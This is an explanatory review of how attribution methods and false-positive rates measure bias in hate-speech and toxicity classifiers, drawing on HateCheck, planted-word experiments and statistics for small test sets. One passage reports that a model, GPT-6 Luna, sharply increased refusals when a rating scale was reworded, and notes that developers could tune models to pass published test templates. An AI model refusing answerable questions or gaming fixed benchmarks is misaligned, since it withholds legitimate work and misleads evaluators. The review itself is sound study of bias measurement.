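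OpenAI's results show why SHAP scores should be read alongside error rates. On ToxiGen, four of its top five entries were identity terms, more than for any other service. Yet it wrongly flagged only 5.6% of the harmless texts in that dataset, and it appeared least biased in the swapping test. SHAP scores computed only on errors can suggest what caused the errors, but not how common they are.

Dhara and Sheth (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, examined the errors of a RoBERTa classifier of toxic comments, which made 118 false positives and 120 false negatives on 4,000 test comments. In the false positives they examined, the attributions concentrated on one word, such as a swear word or a political term. In the false negatives, the attribution scores were weak and spread over many words. They selected a few typical cases and did not count how often each pattern occurred.

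### Words planted in the training data

Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, tested attribution methods on biases that they had created themselves. They added made-up words to copies of ordinary texts and let those words determine the label. They did this with two sets of movie reviews and a set of Wikipedia comments labeled for toxicity, making each dataset 20% larger. They used three kinds of rule:

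- One word decides the label.
- A word decides the label only if a second made-up word is also present.
- Two words decide the label by their order.

They then checked that the classifiers had learned the rules. BERT got at least 99.7% right on texts with planted words, while a BERT trained on the original data got 50%, no better than chance. A method that reflects what the trained classifier relies on should therefore give the planted words the highest scores.

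The table shows the share of top-ranked words that were planted, for BERT on the toxicity data. The researchers looked at the top word for the first rule and the top two for the others, so a value of 0.50 for those other rules could mean that a method always found just one word of the pair.

| Method | One word | Two words together | Two words in order |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME, 3,000 altered texts | 1.00 | 0.59 | 0.78 |
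| Integrated Gradients, best version | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.47 |
| Gradient, size | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

On the movie reviews, LIME was again almost perfect for single words (0.98 and 0.99) and weaker for the two kinds of pair (0.71 to 0.88). This fits the theory for simple rules, in which each word of a necessary pair gets about half the score of a word that decides the output alone, so other words can more easily outrank the paired words.

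With 100 altered texts instead of 3,000, LIME found the single planted word in only 67% of the toxicity comments. Replacing words with a placeholder for unknown words worked better than standard LIME's method of deleting them.

Bastings and colleagues did not test SHAP. Of the methods they tested, Integrated Gradients is the most closely related to SHAP, but it computes its scores differently, so its poor results are weak evidence of how SHAP would have done.

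Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025), in *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, tested a less extreme and more realistic bias than a made-up word that always decides the label. They trained GPT-2, an early language model, on movie reviews in which one actor's name appeared only in positive reviews and another's only in negative ones. Although the names were planted in just 0.3% of the training reviews, accuracy on positive reviews fell from 84% to 54% when the "negative" actor's name replaced the original actor's name.

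They compared the planted name's scores with those of a random name in the same reviews. LIME separated the two better than Integrated Gradients and about as well as their own new method, which traces the decision through the model's attention. But LIME's scores for planted and random names were closer together, relative to their spread, than the new method's were. An auditor may therefore find the bias with LIME by comparing a suspect name with a neutral one, but will find it harder to do so by choosing a cut-off for a single score.

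*Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) tested SHAP against known edits, but scored a language model's internal features instead of words. It used 100 pairs of texts that differed by one inserted or removed cue. SHAP ranked a feature that the edit had changed above an unrelated one 79% of the time for inserted cues and 52% of the time for removed cues. Guessing would give 50%.

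### When the auditor doesn't know what to look for

In all these experiments, the researchers knew which word was planted. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) studied what happens when the auditor doesn't know. They tested Integrated Gradients and three other gradient methods on images, but not SHAP or LIME.

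The researchers trained biased classifiers by planting a cue, such as a hospital's text tag, in the training images for one class. Adding the cue to an image of another class switched these classifiers' prediction to the cue's class more than 85% of the time. The researchers also trained normal classifiers that ignored the cue. They then measured how closely each explanation resembled an ideal one that highlights only the cue, on a scale where 1 means identical and two random images score close to 0.

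Integrated Gradients scored 0.79 for biased classifiers of dog breeds and 0.77 for normal classifiers shown the same tagged images, so it highlighted the tag almost as strongly when the classifier ignored it. The difference was larger for X-rays of hands (0.67 and 0.46), but false alarms were a problem for every method and task.

An explanation can't highlight the tag if the auditor has only images without it, just as SHAP gives no score to a word that doesn't occur in the text. The methods also did poorly with a blurred background, even when the researchers knew about it. The closest equivalent in text may be a bias against a dialect, which isn't tied to any single word.

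The team also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. Participants answered on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely), and only some of them knew that the classifier might rely on a planted cue. These are the median answers for the biased classifier:

| Explanation shown | Not told about possible cues | Told about possible cues |
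|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad, a gradient method | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV, a test of named concepts | 3 | 2 |

SmoothGrad made people somewhat more cautious, but even those who knew about the possible cues did not reject the biased classifier. Their median rating for it was only one point below the 4 they gave a normal classifier. Informed participants rejected the biased classifier only when they used TCAV, which measures how strongly the output depends on a concept the user names, such as the tag.

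*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes the pessimistic conclusion about unknown cues. It proposes a different way to compare explanation methods when the cues are unknown and argues that some of the methods may be effective.

### Three conditions for success

Attributions seem to work best when the auditor already suspects a particular word, when the text is a false positive, and when the classifier relies on that word alone. The support for these conditions is uneven:

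| Case | Suspect word known? | Texts explained | Is one word enough? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SOC on the Gab classifier | yes | mixed, 77% harmless | often | found names that caused errors |
| SHAP on commercial services | no | errors only | for neutral mentions | found "gay", which swaps confirmed |
| LIME, one planted word | no | texts with the word | yes | nearly perfect |
| LIME, two planted words | no | texts with both words | no | found 59% to 88% of the words |
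| SHAP on HateCheck | yes | correctly flagged hate speech | varies | missed a large difference |

The third condition has the best evidence, because Bastings and colleagues changed the rule while keeping the method and the type of classifier the same. The other comparisons differ in several ways at once.

SHAP's failure on HateCheck fits the condition about false positives, because Balkır and colleagues explained only hateful sentences. The Gab study is a partial exception because its texts included hateful posts, but most of the texts were harmless. SOC also replaces the neighboring words, so an identity term gets less credit for combining with an insult. None of these studies ran SHAP on both the correctly flagged texts and the false positives of the same classifiers, which would test the condition directly.

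Knowing the suspect word in advance seems to matter less for computing attribution scores than for checking them. LIME found the planted words without any hint, and a hint did not help people who used SmoothGrad. But to check a score by deleting or swapping a word, an auditor must first choose the word. Hartmann and colleagues swapped 34 terms chosen in advance, which did not include "mormon", "hindu" or "chinese". SHAP identified all three in the services' false positives, so an auditor could add them to the next round of swaps.

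## How far can false-positive rates be trusted as the yardstick?

SHAP gave two classifiers nearly the same score for "Muslims", although one flagged 35 of 45 harmless sentences about Muslims and the other flagged 10. This counts against SHAP only if the error counts are a good measure of bias. Those counts come from a small number of sentences, written in a particular style and judged at a fixed threshold. The gap between 10 and 35 is too large to be chance, but some smaller differences in the same data could be. A high false-positive rate on HateCheck is also stronger evidence of bias than a low one is of its absence.

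### The precision of a rate from 45 sentences

HateCheck's 45 harmless sentences about a group are a small sample of the harmless things people might write about it. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats test questions as random draws from a much larger set of possible questions. On this assumption, we can calculate how far a measured rate is likely to be from the true one:

standard error = √( rate × (1 − rate) / number of sentences )

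The usual 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the rate, but it works badly for small samples. If a classifier wrongly flags one of 45 sentences, the interval runs from −0.02 to 0.07, although a rate can't be negative. If it flags none, the interval has zero width, which wrongly implies that the false-positive rate is known to be exactly zero.

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, found in simulations with 100 questions that these 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. They recommend Bayesian intervals or the Wilson interval, an older formula that stays between 0 and 1. In the simulations of *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026), with 50 yes-or-no items, a standard interval contained the true value 88% of the time and the Wilson interval 95%. These are the Wilson intervals for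 some of the counts in the 2022 comparison, and for a count of zero:

| Harmless sentences flagged, of 45 | False-positive rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 to 0.08 |
| 1 | 0.02 | 0.004 to 0.12 |
| 10 | 0.22 | 0.13 to 0.36 |
| 16 | 0.36 | 0.23 to 0.50 |
| 35 | 0.78 | 0.64 to 0.87 |

The intervals for 10 and 35 are far apart. Both classifiers judged the same 45 sentences, so we can also compare them sentence by sentence, as Miller recommends. The paper gives only totals, but in the least favorable case consistent with them, Founta-abuse alone flagged 35 sentences and Davidson-abuse alone flagged the other 10. If the classifiers were equally likely to be the one that flags a sentence, a split that uneven would occur less than once in a thousand times.

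A smaller difference in the same data fails this test. Davidson-abuse flagged 14 harmless sentences about women and 10 about Muslims. Even if the results for the two groups differed on only four templates, all flagged for women alone, chance would produce a split that one-sided one time in eight. The data therefore don't show that this classifier treats the two groups differently.

All these calculations assume that the sentences are independent. The 45 sentences about each group come from different templates, but some templates are similar, and a classifier that gets one wrong may well get a similar one wrong too. The dependence is much stronger across groups, because HateCheck's 315 neutral and positive sentences about its seven groups come from only 45 templates. Treating them as 315 separate pieces of evidence would greatly overstate the precision.

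Miller corrects for this by treating related questions as clusters. On one reading test with many questions per passage, the correction tripled the standard error. If similarities between templates doubled the standard error here, the 45 sentences would be equivalent to about 11 independent ones. The intervals for the two rates would widen to 0.07–0.51 and 0.49–0.93, but the difference between the classifiers would still be distinguishable from zero.

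Ethayarajh (2020) is more pessimistic about bias tests in general. In *Is Your Classifier Actually Biased?*, he calculates that establishing a gap of 5 percentage points between two groups with 95% confidence takes more than 11,900 examples. For the 90 harmless sentences about women and Muslims, the same formula requires a gap of about 60 points, which only three of the six classifiers in the 2022 comparison exceed. But the formula assumes that the results vary as much as possible, and it does not account for the pairing of sentences. A paired comparison also establishes the gaps of roughly 50 points in the two Vidgen classifiers.

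### What a low rate leaves open

A classifier that flags none of the 45 sentences could still have an underlying false-positive rate of up to 8% on sentences of the same kind. The result puts no limit on its rate for other kinds of sentence. Röttger and colleagues say that a good result on one of their tests shows only that a particular weakness is absent. They regard using HateCheck results to make broad claims about a model's quality as misuse, and recommend using HateCheck alongside tests on real posts.

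They also note that the suite has no conversations, images or language that changes over time, and that it covers only seven groups. It does not test combinations of identities, although one interviewee, a Black woman, described receiving abuse that was both racist and sexist.

False-positive rates can change a lot outside English. For the multilingual version, Röttger and colleagues trained one classifier on Spanish, Italian and Portuguese tweets and tested it in ten languages. It flagged 11% of the neutral mentions of groups in Polish and 56% in Arabic. The rates differed widely even between two of the training languages, at 16% for Italian and 43% for Portuguese. The groups and sentences differ somewhat between languages, so the comparison is not exact, but a low rate in one language clearly doesn't guarantee a low rate in another.

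New test sentences can also expose a bias that earlier ones missed. *Hatebench in the era of safer LLMs* (2026) repeated an earlier study that tested hate-speech detectors on text written by language models. Among the texts about gay people, Perspective flagged 87 correctly as hateful and 508 wrongly, including one that began "Gay people are awesome". About six in seven of its flags for this group were wrong, a pattern the original study had not found.

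### Changing the wording

Seshadri, Pezeshkpour and Singh (2022), in *Quantifying Social Biases Using Templates is Unreliable*, tested whether bias measures change when templates are reworded. They rewrote templates from earlier bias tests by hand, keeping the meaning. For toxicity, they wrote 43 variants of five templates from Jigsaw. For example, they changed "[NAME] is a/an [ADJ] [IDENTITY]" to "[NAME] can be described as a/an [ADJ] [IDENTITY]".

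They ran both sets through a RoBERTa classifier trained on Wikipedia comments. Like the Jigsaw researchers, they added up the gaps between each identity term's error rate and the overall rate. With the new wording, the sum for false positives fell from 7.69 to 5.78 (25%), while the sum for missed toxic sentences rose from 1.22 to 2.77 (127%). False-positive rates still varied more across identity terms than the rates of missed toxic sentences did, but the reverse was true for one of the five templates. About 95% of the test sentences came from a single template, so the totals mostly reflect how the classifier handled that one.

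A second test, on sentiment classifiers, checked whether the male and female versions of a template differed by a statistically significant amount. Of 40 reworded templates, 13 gave a different result from the original. In nine of them a significant difference disappeared, in three a new one appeared, and in one the direction reversed. *The Tail Wagging the Dog* (2022), written at the same time, reports findings consistent with these from a wider set of models.

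*BiAxisBias* (2026) asked eight language models the same question in five equivalent wordings, and 17.1% of the answers changed at least once. More wordings give more chances for a change, so the study also compared three wordings with three identical repetitions. The answers changed in 10.5% of cases with different wordings and in 6.3% with the same wording, so some of the variation would occur without any rewording. The ranking of the models from least to most biased stayed mostly the same, and most of the changes were in the middle.

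Other recent work also suggests that the size of a measured bias can change more easily than whether the bias appears at all. *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (2026) measured how clearly a language model's internal representations separate sentences about different groups. The separation roughly halved when natural paraphrases replaced the templates, but it was still almost perfect for practical purposes. Separation is a different quantity from a false-positive rate, so false-positive rates may not change by the same amount.

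Another weakness of a fixed set of published templates is that a developer could train a model to do well on exactly those sentences. *Seeing Is Locating* (2026) looked for this in two models that rated places on qualities such as how intelligent the residents are. Neither model showed less bias under the original wording than under four alternatives. The new wording mainly changed how often one of them, GPT-6 Luna, refused to answer. In one setting, its refusals on intelligence rose from 10% to 61% when the rating scale was reversed.

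The most direct evidence about HateCheck comes from Jin, Wanner and Shvets (2024), in *GPT-HateCheck*. They had GPT-3.5 write new sentences for most of HateCheck's functions and used a second model to filter out unsuitable ones, which left 4,731. By standard measures, these sentences are more varied and more natural than the templates. They then compared the average scores that HateBERT, a version of BERT retrained for abusive language, gave to both sets:

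| Sentences | HateCheck | GPT-HateCheck |
|---|---|---|
| Hateful | 0.911 | 0.765 |
| Not hateful | 0.633 | 0.356 |

On HateCheck, the classifier looks better at catching hate and more prone to false alarms. The generated set is also an imperfect standard. People who checked a sample agreed with the intended label for 93% of the sentences. One example of supposedly non-hateful abuse demands that all heterosexuals "be eradicated", although HateCheck's definition protects sexual orientation.

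Wording affects the 2022 comparison less than the tests that Seshadri and colleagues examined, because each false-positive rate covers 45 templates instead of one or a handful. Rewording a single template can change a rate by only two percentage points. But if short, simple sentences make all classifiers look more over-sensitive, as they did with HateBERT, a rate of 0.78 may overestimate the rate on real posts. The ranking of the classifiers could still be right. Rerunning all six on reworded sentences would test this.

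### Effects that don't cross the threshold

A false-positive rate is calculated from the classifier's final decisions, so a rise in the classifier's score affects the rate only if the score crosses the decision threshold. SHAP and LIME usually explain the score itself. Attributions and false-positive rates can therefore give different results about bias even when both are accurate.

Suppose two invented classifiers look only at whether "Muslims" occurs, and we test them on harmless sentences like "I live with two Muslims":

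| | Output without "Muslims" | Output with "Muslims" | SHAP score of "Muslims" | False-positive rate, threshold 0.4 | Threshold 0.5 | Threshold 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier P | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.40 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Classifier Q | 0.35 | 0.55 | 0.20 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

At a threshold of 0.5, Q flags every sentence and P flags none, yet the attribution on "Muslims" is twice as high for P. For a website that deletes posts at 0.5, the false-positive rate is the right measure for these sentences, since the site would delete them only if it used Q. But the word changes P's output more, which matters if the website lowers its threshold to 0.4 or if moderators review posts in order of score. It also matters for posts with slightly sharper wording. If a mildly critical phrase adds 0.10 to either classifier's output, P will score a sentence about Muslims at 0.55 and flag it, but will score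 the other sentences at only 0.15.

HateBERT's average scores for harmless sentences show how much the threshold can matter in practice. They are 0.633 on HateCheck and 0.356 on the generated set, so a threshold of 0.5 falls between them, while 0.3 is below both and 0.7 is above both.

The threshold may also have influenced the comparison between SHAP and sufficiency. Balkır and colleagues estimated sufficiency using only the classifier's predicted labels, which are also all that a false-positive rate uses. This shared reliance on labels could explain part of sufficiency's closer match with the error rates. Davidson-abuse may also have given many harmless sentences about Muslims a score just below its threshold, in which case SHAP's similar scores for the two classifiers would be less of a mistake than they seem. The average output on the 45 sentences would settle this, but the paper reports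 only the share of sentences flagged.

One remedy is to report the false-positive rate at many thresholds. *How AI Fails* (2025) did this for a toxicity classifier. The rate was higher for African American English than for standard American English at every threshold except the extremes, so the conclusion doesn't depend on the choice of threshold.

Another option is to use a measure without a threshold. *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (2019) proposes three, all based on the AUC. The one closest to measuring over-sensitivity is the probability that a random harmless comment about a group scores lower than a random toxic comment that doesn't mention the group. If this probability is well below 1, no single threshold will separate the two kinds of comment.

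These measures also miss some problems. If toxic comments all score 0.9, P and Q both get a perfect 1, because their harmless sentences still rank below the toxic ones. An older measure of this type, Pinned AUC, misleads when the share of toxic comments differs between groups, according to *Limitations of Pinned AUC for Measuring Unintended Bias* (2019).

### Gaps behind a high overall score

With the newest classifiers, which error rate is used matters more than how precisely it is measured. The four large language models that Wang and Song tested had a balanced accuracy (the average of their accuracy on HateCheck's hateful and non-hateful sentences) of 0.953 to 0.966, which most people would accept as good enough.

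To compare groups, the researchers used the 421 templates that exist in identical form for all seven groups, 325 of them hateful and 96 not. For each group, they calculated

excess error = average over templates of [ error on this group's sentence − average error on the other six groups' sentences ]

where an error counts as 1 and a correct answer as 0. Here are the results for hateful sentences, in percentage points:

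| Model | Balanced accuracy | Excess misses, women | Excess misses, immigrants |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Flash | 0.966 | 4.4 | 0.8 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 0.965 | 1.6 | −0.2 |
| Hy4 Preview | 0.959 | 8.3 | 2.9 |
| MiniMax M3.1 Flash | 0.953 | 0.6 | −0.2 |

MiniMax has the lowest balanced accuracy but the smallest gap for women. A buyer choosing between MiniMax and Hy4 by balanced accuracy would prefer Hy4, which has by far the largest gap. The gap has little effect on balanced accuracy because sentences about women are a small part of the test. To close it, Hy4 would have to catch about 27 more of HateCheck's 2,563 hateful sentences, which would raise its balanced accuracy only from 0.959 to about 0.964.

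The identity swaps also guard against overstating bias. GLM wrongly flagged 10.4% of non-hateful sentences about Black people, and at most 3.6% for any other group. But 8 of its 13 errors on the sentences about Black people were reclaimed slurs, which members of a group use among themselves without hostility, and HateCheck includes such sentences only for some groups. On identical templates, the excess for Black people fell to 3.6 points, with an interval from 0.2 to 7.8, so the raw gap came largely from differences between the test sentences. The 2022 comparison avoids this problem because its harmless sentences about women and Muslims share templates.

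Excess error measures only differences between groups. A model that flagged every friendly sentence about every group would have zero excess error and zero individual unfairness, so tests that swap identity terms can't replace the plain false-positive rate.

A language model's error rate also depends on its prompt. Melis and colleagues found that Llama-3 often flagged text that wasn't hateful, and that adding a definition of hate speech to the prompt reduced these errors. When Wang and Song added HateCheck's definition, which lists sex as a protected characteristic, Hy4's excess misses for women fell only from 8.3 to 6.7 points and DeepSeek's from 4.4 to 2.6. Neither change was statistically significant.

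The definition raised Hy4's excess misses for immigrants from 2.9 to 6.7 points because it mentions national and ethnic origin but not immigration status. Hy4's output gave this omission as the reason for no longer flagging 13 sentences it had caught before. HateCheck counts these as errors because it treats immigrants as a group defined by national origin. Someone who read the definition literally might agree with Hy4's labels, so an error rate partly measures agreement with the benchmark's choices.

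All four models came from Chinese companies, and the sentences were all in English, so models from other developers may have different gaps.

### Fair outcomes and fair reasoning

Even a perfectly measured error rate might not be enough to show whether a classifier is fair. In their 2022 review, Balkır and colleagues distinguish outcome fairness, which concerns only the decisions and how they affect different groups or individuals, from procedural fairness, which concerns how the model reaches those decisions. For a program that sorts résumés, outcome fairness might mean equal acceptance rates for men and women, while procedural fairness might mean relying on skills rather than names or pronouns. Anti-discrimination law similarly distinguishes disparate impact, when a practice harms one group more than others, from disparate treatment, when someone is treated differently because of their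 group.

Almost all fairness measures in machine learning research, including false-positive rates, concern outcomes. People use explanation methods to see whether a model's reasoning is acceptable, which is closer to procedural fairness. On this view, an attribution and an error rate can disagree because they measure different things.

The case for judging a classifier by its outcomes is that they are what people experience. Someone whose post about their mosque is deleted is harmed whatever the classifier's reasons. Outcomes are also easier to check, because anyone can read a harmless sentence and see that the flag was wrong. Explanations require more interpretation, and a developer can manipulate them to hide a bias. Balkır and colleagues also warn that users may not recognize a bias when an explanation reveals it. If a classifier wrongly flags reclaimed slurs, a high score on the slur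 may seem justified to someone who doesn't know how the group uses the word.

One reason to examine a classifier's reasoning is that no finite test can cover every sentence. A classifier can pass on 45 sentences and fail on the next one, and it can correctly flag "I hate Muslims" only because the sentence contains "Muslims". If we knew that it relied on the name, we could predict false positives on untested sentences. There is also a moral argument, independent of consequences, that a decision about someone's post should rest on what the post says, even when a bad reason happens to give the right result.

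Fair reasoning is hard to define. Balkır and colleagues observe that, without a better definition, people usually check whether the model uses words associated with a protected group and treat any use as a fault. The ideal becomes a "colourblind" model that ignores such words. Balkır and colleagues suspect that this ideal has the same problems as "fairness through unawareness", the much-criticized idea that a model is fair if it never receives information about protected characteristics. A model can often infer the group from other details, so a classifier that ignores "Muslims" may still react to "mosque" or "Ramadan".

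The objection is stronger for hate speech, because its definition refers to protected groups. If a classifier ignored all identity terms, each term would have an attribution of zero, but the classifier would miss much of the hate speech. A low score on "women" is therefore not a sign of fair reasoning in a hate-speech classifier, though it may be in a program that sorts résumés.

A better standard would specify how the classifier should use the identity term. Balkır and colleagues expect a sound classifier to show high necessity and low sufficiency for the term. By this standard, the classifier may use the mention of a group in its decision but should not flag a text for that mention alone. We can also test this without seeing inside the classifier, by changing the words and recording its decisions.

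Like false-positive rates, SHAP and LIME scores are calculated from the classifier's outputs, without direct access to its reasoning. SHAP and LIME use outputs on altered texts, while false-positive rates use outputs on complete sentences with known labels. When the two disagree about over-sensitivity on those sentences at the threshold a platform uses, the false-positive rate is more trustworthy because it counts the errors that the attribution scores are supposed to predict.
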